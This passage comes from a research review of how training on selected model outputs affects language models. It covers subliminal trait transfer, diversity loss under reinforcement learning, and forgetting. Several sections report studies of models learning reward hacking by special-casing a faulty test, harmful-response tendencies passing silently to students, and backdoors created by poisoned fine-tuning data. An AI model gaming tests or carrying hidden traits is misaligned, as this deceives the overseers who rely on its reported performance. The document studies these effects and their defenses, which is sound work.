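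Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute that LoRA itself is responsible. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favorite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with a rank-1 LoRA add-on. But penalizing large parameter changes also strengthened the effect, as did using more data. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 add-on to pass on the trait. Large developers often have that much data, so full fine-tuning may not protect them.

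### Checked answers and hidden selection

The number experiments differ greatly from ordinary training on best responses. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested a closer case in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. They had animal-loving teacher models solve school mathematics problems with written reasoning, then kept only solutions that reached the correct final answer and did not mention the animal. This amounts to selection by a verifier plus a filter for the trait. Students based on Gemma became 13 percentage points more likely to name the teacher's animal, on average over the course of training. In the other four models, the average increase was about one point or less. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose substantially in all five.

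In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested a more worrying trait, how models respond to harmful requests. They changed this trait in teachers by altering their activations, then trained students only on benign data. The transfer ratio reached 0.61 in Qwen2.5. The data filter checked for garbled text but not for the trait, so some of the transfer could have come from signs that a careful judge would notice.

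Selection can also introduce a trait that the model writing the responses never had. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote five sequences of numbers for each prompt. A judge model had a system prompt that made it favor an animal, and it chose the sequence whose probability increased most under that system prompt. Training on these choices shifted the model toward the judge's animal. The shift varied across the three animals tested, and a second round strengthened it in some cases.

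In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) generated random numbers with ordinary software, estimated how training on each would affect a model's favorite animal, and left some out of training. In this preliminary work, which used no teacher or biased judge, the omissions alone changed the animal the model named. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model.

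Both teams calculated how their choices related to the target trait. A reward model that scores helpfulness doesn't do this, so any hidden bias in its scores would probably have a weaker effect. Still, these experiments show that a set of responses can be biased as a whole even if each response in it was approved.

Traits can pass between model families through ordinary language. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes transferring positive sentiment about Catholicism, the United Kingdom and Stalin through normal-looking text. Feng, Springer and colleagues report that follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in such data, and that human readers and language models could often identify them. A better judge might therefore catch some of these cases. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also found transfer through selected preference data,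 using four student models unrelated to the one that guided the selection.

### Learning to cheat from honest answers

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. A program could pass every test only by treating the incorrect one as a special case, which counted as a hack.

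The team generated the answers with a system prompt telling the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and the model produced hacks 28% of the time. They drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and filtered out any remaining hacks. Azarbal also checked the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed, leaving 146 honest examples.

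Sampling ten answers per problem helped keep problems in the honest dataset even when the model usually cheated on them. A model that hacks a problem 80% of the time still has an 89% chance of giving at least one honest answer in ten independent tries.

The team then trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples. When the training data kept the original system prompt, the model hacked less than before. When the team removed the prompt's instruction to pass the tests at any cost, training on the same honest answers made the model hack significantly more on new problems of the same kind.

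Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to the written reasoning that preceded each answer. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for 10, 20 and 0. The model noted the error and considered a workaround, then wrote a correct program. The original prompt would account for this attention to the tests, but when training leaves that prompt out, the model learns to think about passing tests when nobody has asked it to.

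Results from other models support this account. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. Subliminal learning alone probably would not have produced this difference in all these models. It may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the examples and showed the largest increase.

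Training on the programs without the reasoning would be a more direct test. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable, but the team had not done it. They had confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They thought the effect was almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

Training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with it. A model trained on hacks with the instruction can learn not to hack unless told to, which makes this comparison less alarming. The labels in this experiment were perfect only for the final programs. A judge who also read the reasoning could have rejected many of the suspicious examples, whereas reading the lists of numbers would not have revealed the preference for owls.

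### What developers can do about it

A preference hidden in a list of numbers can't be found by searching for a word, as ChatGPT's goblins can, so several proposed defenses change the training process instead.

Yanagisawa and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model's token probabilities. They kept it at full strength for the first pass through the data, then gradually reduced it to zero. In the mathematics experiments, the probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points with the penalty, compared with 3.3 without it. Accuracy rose by an average of 22 points with the penalty and 23 without it, but Llama-3's gain was about 7 points smaller with the penalty. Rewording the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers worked less consistently.

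Yanagisawa and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the finding by Feng, Springer and colleagues that penalties strengthen subliminal learning. The two teams penalized different things, which may explain the disagreement. Yanagisawa and colleagues limited how closely the student could match the teacher's unusual token choices, which carry the hidden signal. In the number experiments, Feng, Springer and colleagues limited the size of the parameter changes, and acquiring the teacher's preference may be a way to match its numbers with small changes.

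Other defenses depend on knowing which trait to look for. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) limited how far the model moved during training along an internal direction associated with a known trait, which reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. Inoculation prompting requests the unwanted behavior during training so that the model associates the behavior with the request. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) notes that the method's success can depend on how precisely the prompt names the trait.

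*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces a method that needs no prior knowledge of the trait. The method was tested on only one model, and it relies on the trait appearing consistently across tasks, but a backdoor is a behavior that appears only after a particular trigger.

To address reasoning about cheating, Azarbal and others reversed the prompt change. In their method, recontextualization, they generate answers with prompts that discourage misbehavior, then train on those answers with prompts that tolerate it.

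Checking each dataset separately can also miss effects that appear only when datasets are combined. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that examples with little effect on their own could create a backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting examples.

### Traits over successive generations

Vo and colleagues tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on number sequences that the previous model had written. The original teacher mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 56% in the first generation and 21% in the tenth, while the untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

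The trait lasted longer inside the models than in their answers. In the tenth generation, the internal shift associated with owls was still about 57% as large as the teacher's. Without the default system prompt, these models never mentioned owls, so a test of their answers would have missed the trait even though the shift was still detectable. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because the filter let most of the data through, so the rates may not be typical.

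Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied seven traits, including sycophancy, without filtering them out of the text. When each generation started from the same initial model, the traits mostly faded or held steady. Only 12 of the 270 runs that trained models on generated documents amplified a trait. Traits reliably grew stronger when each generation continued from the previous one's parameters and was trained to prefer the previous model's outputs to the initial model's.

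None of these experiments combined hidden traits, many generations and selection for quality, so we can only infer what would happen in that case. A judge that scores only quality should neither strengthen nor weaken an unrelated trait. If each generation restarts from the same base model, a hidden trait would probably fade, as the preference for owls did. If training continues from the previous generation's parameters, the model already has the trait, so the selected data doesn't need to pass it on. A judge that even slightly favors the trait could then strengthen it in every round.

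Restarting from the base model to get rid of a bad habit may also fail if the developer then trains the new copy on the old model's best answers. The two models share a starting point, which is the condition under which subliminal learning works best, so the habit could return through answers that showed no sign of it.

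## Learning from answers better than the model could give

Training a model on answers it could not have given, written by a person or a stronger model, can make it worse after a single round, even when the answers are correct, varied and free of hidden traits. The harm comes from the gap between those answers and what the model already knows or can do.

### Facts the model doesn't know

Suppose a contractor answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", a fact the model didn't pick up in pretraining. SFT on this example makes the model more likely to give a specific, confident answer to a question it could not have answered correctly. If no training example includes a response like "I don't know", such responses become less likely. The model may learn the fact, but it may also learn to name a plausible place whenever it hasn't learned the right one.

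Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each question 170 times, with ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and fine-tuned the model on each for up to 50 passes through the data. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

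The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes. If the team stopped training there, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it reproduced every training example, but its accuracy on facts it already knew had fallen. The drop was largest in a model trained only on unknown facts. On questions the original model had reliably answered, its accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained only on well-known facts stayed above 98%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were absent from the training data, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming who founded something.

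One remedy is to train on admissions of ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". Their results imply these shares of all test questions:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Passes | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 5–10 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 | 39% | 61% | 0% |
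| "I don't know" | 5–10 | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34% | 21% | 44% |

The new labels cut wrong answers by more than half, but the model also declined some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Removing the unknown facts from the training data also prevented most of the damage from long training.

These results come from one model and very short answers, but related work supports the explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that other researchers found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way they were trained to respond to unfamiliar examples, whether with confident answers or admissions of ignorance.

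### Style without substance

A weaker model can copy the tone and layout of a stronger model's answers much more easily than their content. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data from ChatGPT, including conversations that users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

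The fine-tuned model imitated ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model did so 13% of the time and the fine-tuned one 81%. Two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt matched in this way 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The crowd workers had missed many of the errors. If such judges had picked the training data for another round, they would probably have kept many confidently worded mistakes.

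The same model did better with narrow imitation, scoring 27% after training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written to resemble the test. This result is consistent with the harm from unknown facts if the pairs mainly taught the model to retrieve facts it already had, which is how Gudibande and colleagues saw fine-tuning in general. They concluded that matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks would require either far more imitation data or better base models.

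That conclusion was about the small models and chat logs of early 2023, and distillation has since gone much further, especially for reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that in relatively small models, SFT on a stronger model's outputs can produce better reasoning than RL. One likely reason is that a worked solution, unlike an isolated fact, breaks a problem into steps. A small model may be able to learn each step even if it would never have found the whole solution.

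### Mistakes that compound

Expert demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake, because experts make so few. Robotics researchers met this problem long before chatbots existed. For example, a program might learn to steer in a racing game by copying a skilled player who always stays on the track. If the program drifts toward the edge, the view there appears nowhere in its training data, so it steers badly and drifts further.

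Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* how quickly these errors can accumulate. Suppose a task has T steps, and the learner errs with probability ε at each step while it is still on the expert's path. If it recovered from every error immediately, it would make about Tε mistakes. Without recovery, the number can grow in proportion to T²ε, because a longer task has more steps where the learner can first go wrong and more steps afterward that the error can affect.

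*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple version of the argument. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a learner that is lost from then on gets the remaining T − t + 1 steps wrong. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of wrong steps is:

| Steps in the task | Learner recovers at once | Learner never recovers |
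|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

If the learner never recovers from a mistake, lengthening a task from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of wrong steps by about 90. Beyond that, the growth slows only because the number of wrong steps can't exceed the length of the task.

A language model faces a similar problem because it chooses each token based on the tokens it has already written. Flawless proofs contain no wrong lines followed by corrections, so a model trained only on them gets no practice at continuing from its own errors.

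Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's runs and then attempts the task itself. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then retrains on the old and new data together, and the process repeats.

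If the trained learner errs with probability ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterward. Suppose the expert can always recover at a cost of three steps, so u = 3. Over 100 steps with ε = 0.001, the expected extra cost is then at most 0.3 steps, compared with 4.9 for the learner that never recovers. When some errors are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

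The quadratic result is a worst case, and it may overstate the danger for language models. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies imitation with the logarithmic loss, the standard objective in SFT. It proves that mistakes grow only in proportion to T if the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the learner uses the same parameters at every step, and the learner can represent the expert's behavior exactly. The last condition is the most doubtful here, because a small model probably can't represent everything a much stronger one does. Mistakes can also grow quadratically if the expert sometimes chooses at random.

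### Forgetting and generalization

RL avoids part of this problem because it trains a model on its own attempts, including those that went wrong. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared RL with SFT on tasks whose rules or images changed after training. In one task, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model followed instructions through city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

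| Change after training | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game: new values for face cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation: left and right, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Card game with images: red suits, not black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images: new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

SFT made the model worse in all four tests. The fall to 1.3% suggests that the model kept giving compass directions whatever the instructions were. However, the RL version could also revise its answer after feedback from a verifier, so learning from its own answers instead of outside ones was not the only difference. In the card game, ten rounds of checking improved performance under the new rule by 6 points, compared with 0.5 for a single round.

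The evidence on forgetting isolates the cause better. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, then tested skills it had before the training, such as general knowledge and programming. When SFT and RL reached the same accuracy on the new task, the SFT models had forgotten much more.

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own outputs and also learns from wrong answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Two trained on the model's own outputs and two on outside answers, and one method in each pair also used wrong answers as negative examples. The two methods that used the model's own outputs preserved earlier skills better, and the negative examples made little difference. One of these two trained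 only on the model's correct answers, which amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a fresh batch at every step. By this measure, training a model on its own best responses is one of the safer ways to teach it new skills.

The proposed explanation is that the further training moves a model's answers on the new task, as measured by KL divergence, the more the model forgets about other tasks. This measure accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

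Training a model on its own correct answers keeps it close to the original. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by method A 40% of the time, solves it by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Keeping only the correct answers leaves 80% A and 20% B, a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. If an outside expert always uses method B, copying the expert moves the model by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Both resulting models are always right, but the second has moved more than three times as far. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal proved that, of all the distributions that are always correct, filtering produces the one closest to the original model.

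Outside answers therefore aren't harmful in themselves. In the image experiment, the team calculated which correct labels were closest to the model's existing behavior, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. The team tested only moderate-sized models, and it still doesn't know why changing a model's behavior on one task disrupts its skills in others.

### Teachers for the model's own attempts

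Even if the safest text to train on is the model's own, a stronger teacher can still evaluate it. In on-policy distillation, a close relative of DAgger, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its probability for each token the student chose. Training then moves the student toward the teacher on those tokens. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method for a speech model, with the teacher still giving feedback after the student makes a mistake.

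A stronger teacher may be expensive or unavailable, so Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used the model as its own teacher. The teacher copy is given the question and an expert's demonstration, while the student copy is given only the question and generates an answer. Training then moves the student's token probabilities closer to the teacher's. On a tool-use task, the model was right 42% of the time on its own and every time with a demonstration. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained with SFT did, at 0.68 nats compared with 1.26.

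Self-distillation can teach a model new facts. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on previously unseen Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. After ordinary SFT on questions about the articles, the model gave fully correct answers 80% of the time, compared with 89% after self-distillation. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, SFT scored 80% and self-distillation 98%. When the model learned three skills one after another, self-distillation preserved the earlier ones, while SFT repeatedly overwrote them.

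Self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT. It also did worse than SFT in a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak at learning from a demonstration to be a useful teacher. Some student models picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." even though they had been given no text to refer to.

A more serious problem appears in models that reason at length before answering. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave full solutions to mathematics problems to the teacher copy. All five reasoning models they trained this way got worse at competition problems. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and the least affected model's fell from 61.2% to 60.4%. Training the smallest model with a larger teacher raised its score to 39.2% when the teacher didn't have the solutions, but lowered it to 35.0% when the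 teacher had them.

The likely cause is that a teacher with the solution has little reason to express doubt. Words such as "wait" and "maybe" often mark the points where a reasoning model reconsiders. An ordinary teacher made students more likely to use these words, but a teacher with the solution made them less likely to, so its students checked their work and backtracked less often. These students did as well as before or better when limited to short answers, but worse when they could reason for longer. Like flawless demonstrations, a teacher that knew the solution deprived students of practice at recovering from errors.

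Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues reported a result that partly conflicts with that of Kaur and colleagues. They used self-distillation to train a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions, and its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%. SFT on the same data lowered it to 23.5%. The lack of written reasoning in the medical data may explain the difference, since Kaur and colleagues also found much less damage when the teacher saw only the final answer. Medical questions may also depend less than competition mathematics on long searches for a solution.

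### How far a model has to move

Training a model on its own outputs changes it less partly because it usually learns less from them. If a model is right with probability p, any version that is always right must be at least −ln p nats from the original. That minimum is 0.69 nats for a model that is right half the time and 6.9 nats for one that is right once in a thousand tries, wherever the training answers come from. A model that is right so rarely also seldom produces a correct answer to select. If p = 0, it never produces one, and any improvement would need outside information.

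Chu and colleagues ran into this limit when they applied RL to the card game without SFT first. Every run failed because the base model's rambling answers left the verifier nothing to score. SFT on outside examples fixed the format, and RL could then improve the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had not needed this step, a difference they attribute to the base model. But when too much SFT had made a model overfit to the old rules, RL could not restore its ability to handle new ones.

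PaLM 2-S also learned the most from facts it had got right only some of the time. At the early stopping point, Gekhman and colleagues measured 43.6% accuracy after training on these facts, compared with 40.5% after training on facts the model had always got right and 37.5% after training on facts it had never got right.

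## What one round of training on good answers does to diversity

Training a model on its own correct answers does little damage to its other skills, but it may make the answers more alike. The case for degradation starts from the premise that selecting answers reduces a model's variety, and researchers have measured this effect in many real language models. How much variety is lost depends on whether the model copies examples or maximizes a score, and on whether it also learns from its bad answers.

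### Copying examples and maximizing a score

In an early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT with RL. They trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, using SFT on human-written summaries. To make another version, they trained the first one further with RL, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

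The RL version wrote better summaries of Reddit posts, and also of news articles, which it had not trained on. But its 16 summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT version's. The two versions did not differ on a third measure of diversity, which counts how often sentences contradict each other.

RL also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Best-of-16 selection with the same reward model did not, so the reward model's preferences can't fully explain that loss of variety. The team did not train a model on the answers that best-of-16 selected. In a second task, following general instructions, they found no meaningful differences in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

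SFT doesn't always preserve variety either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. If people split evenly between yes and no on a survey question, two of their answers match 50% of the time. If a model says yes 90% of the time, two of its answers match 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. The ratio of the model's figure to the human one is 1.64, and any ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little.

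Small samples push this ratio up. If a model learns the exact proportions in four answers from the evenly split population, two of its own answers will match 62.5% of the time on average, because most samples of four are lopsided. The way the model answered before training can push the ratio up or down. In tests on three large surveys, three of four small chat models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, some models wrote more varied solutions than people did, and the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. With enough human examples, SFT moved the ratios toward 1, whether they started above or below it.

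SFT therefore teaches a model roughly as much variety as its examples contain, provided there are enough of them. This is compatible with Klypa and Cherednichenko's warning about SFT, which concerned small datasets. But if a judge has already removed one of two good methods from the examples, adding more examples filtered the same way will only teach the model to leave that method out.

### Learning only from right answers, or only from wrong ones

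Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model only on its good answers, while RL also uses the bad ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, studied learning from good answers and learning from bad answers separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The model attempted each problem eight times, and a verifier checked the final answers. One version learned only from its correct attempts, by making them more probable, and another learned only from its wrong attempts, by making them less probable.

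For comparison, the team also trained versions with two standard RL methods that use both correct and incorrect attempts. GRPO is the group-based method behind DeepSeek-R1, and PPO is an older method that trains a second network to predict scores. A final version, labeled "weighted" in the table, also used both but gave correct attempts a tenth of the usual weight. Each version then made 256 attempts at every problem in three tests. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in 256.

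| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries | AMC23, 1 try | AMC23, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
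| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Learning only from correct attempts raised single-try accuracy on MATH by 11 points, but nearly tripled the share of problems that the model failed in all 256 tries, from 3.1% to 8.8%. The untrained model was ahead with as few as four tries per problem. Learning only from wrong attempts raised single-try accuracy about as much, without reducing the share of problems solved within 256 tries. The MATH figures are the most reliable, since AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

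The team repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B, with its mode for reasoning at length before answering switched off. The model solved 94.5% of MATH problems in one try when that mode was on. With the mode off, learning from wrong attempts raised its score to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%. Learning from correct attempts alone didn't improve the score, probably because it reinforced the short answers the model was already giving.

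Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that wrong answers made little difference to how much a model forgot about other tasks. But wrong answers clearly affect how varied the model's answers remain.

### What happens to the probabilities

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by following a single training step. Suppose a model picks its next token, s, with probability p(s). If the answer is correct, the raw score of s rises in proportion to p(s)(1 − p(s)), and the score of every other token v falls in proportion to p(s)p(v). If the answer is wrong, these changes reverse.

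For example, suppose a solution can continue in three ways. Methods A and B both lead to the right answer and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, while a common mistake has a probability of 0.5. With a step size of 1, the result depends on which attempt the model trains on:

| | Method A | Method B | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| After rewarding A | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
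| After penalizing the mistake | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

When methods A and B are both correct, rewarding A makes B less likely. Penalizing a mistake makes both more likely, roughly in proportion to how likely each already was, so it wouldn't help much if the model was unlikely to use a correct method in the first place.

With unlimited attempts at each problem, learning from successes and learning from mistakes would be identical, because raising the probability of a right answer lowers the probability of a wrong one by the same amount. They differ because training uses only a few attempts at a time. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct, the model has no mistakes to learn from, but learning from successes continues and favors whichever correct solutions happened to be among the eight. A correct method that wasn't among them becomes less likely to appear next time.

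Measurements during training fit this account. Entropy fell quickly in the model that learned only from correct attempts and stayed close to its starting level in the model that learned only from wrong ones. With PPO and GRPO, entropy was between the two.

### Why penalties alone aren't enough

Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of learning only from mistakes, but not when they kept a small reward for correct answers. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, then tried the experiment on three starting models and found that learning either only from mistakes or only from correct answers harmed reasoning.

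How much it hurt to train on only correct answers or only mistakes depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either one, though less than with both, and learning from mistakes alone matched but did not beat ordinary RL at 32 tries. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got worse with either one and improved only with both. Qwen3-8B-Base, when rewarded for correct answers alone, learned to guess the answer without working it out. When it learned only from mistakes, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. Repeated penalties move probability away from likely tokens, and some of it can end up on nonsense.

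Tang and colleagues did confirm the effect on variety. Rewarding correct answers lowered entropy and shortened the model's solutions, while penalizing wrong answers kept entropy up and lengthened them. The model trained on correct answers reused more word sequences from its earlier correct solutions, and the one trained on wrong answers produced more new sequences. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving correct answers half as much weight as wrong ones worked best. Zhu and colleagues had given them a tenth as much, so the right balance is still uncertain, but both results support giving correct answers less weight than wrong ones.

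### Whether RL teaches new solutions

Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's accuracy by making solutions it already finds occasionally more common, or by teaching it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods do only the first. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with one try, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On a test called Minerva, with 128 tries per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher before RL than after.

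The original models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models could. In a small check on two competition problems, the original model also gave high probability to solutions written by the trained one. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its starting model at every number of tries, so the test could detect new abilities where they existed.

One objection is that a model with hundreds of tries can reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues checked solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand and found valid reasoning for most of them, including 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the original model solved. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports a much larger gap between right answers and valid reasoning on 50 hard problems. Before RL, and without its reasoning mode, a model gave the right answer at least once on 48% of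 them but reached it by valid reasoning on only 16%. With the reasoning mode on, the figures were 60% and 50%. Counting only final answers can therefore overstate a model's ability before RL, by amounts that vary widely.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k falls but interpret the fall differently. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, they point out that pass@256 is sensitive only to problems that a model almost never solves. Raising the chance of success per try from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts the chance of solving a problem in 256 tries from 23% to 40%. Raising the per-try chance from 12.5% to 50% makes virtually no difference, because 256 tries were already enough. Most ordinary RL training goes to problems that the model already solves this often, where more training can narrow the range of its answers but can't improve its pass@256.

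The researchers tracked individual problems during training and found that the trained model solved some that the original model had failed in all 256 tries. More problems went from solved to unsolved, so the total did not show these gains. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above its starting level on two hard tests. The original model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, since a model that succeeds on average once in 500 tries will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. The rise in pass@256 is stronger evidence of a real gain, because chance alone would be as likely to lower it.

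The effect also depends on the starting point and length of training. *Steepest Paths First* cites ProRL, a 2025 project in which long training on several subjects brought lasting gains in pass@k. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes RL on a trillion-parameter model. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its single-try accuracy kept climbing. The team concluded that RL first uncovers abilities that pretraining left dormant and then makes them reliable. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to a pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but RL after SFT on solutions to the same questions slightly lowered pass@32. SFT had already raised pass@32 a lot, which may have left fewer abilities for RL to uncover.

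Work from the autumn of 2026 still finds that new abilities are the smaller part of what RL adds. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates them from two other gains, finishing within the length limit and getting known problems right more often. It counts a problem as newly solved only if the original model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. Few problems qualified, even though the test is lenient: a model that solves a problem 10% of the time would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which the original model recovered most of the trained model's accuracy by using its choices at a few uncertain points. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its own evidence that RL adds nothing new "decisive", but the fall in pass@64 it reports, from 0.667 to 0.633, is one problem in 30.

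Yue and colleagues' strong conclusion, that RL adds no new solutions, no longer looks right. The evidence better supports a weaker version, in which most of the improvement comes from solutions the model could already find, and standard training often loses more rare solutions than it gains. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as new. If training takes a model from solving a problem once in 100,000 tries to solving it half the time, it has only made an existing solution more likely, but users can now rely on the model for a problem it almost never solved before.

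### The raters' taste for familiar text

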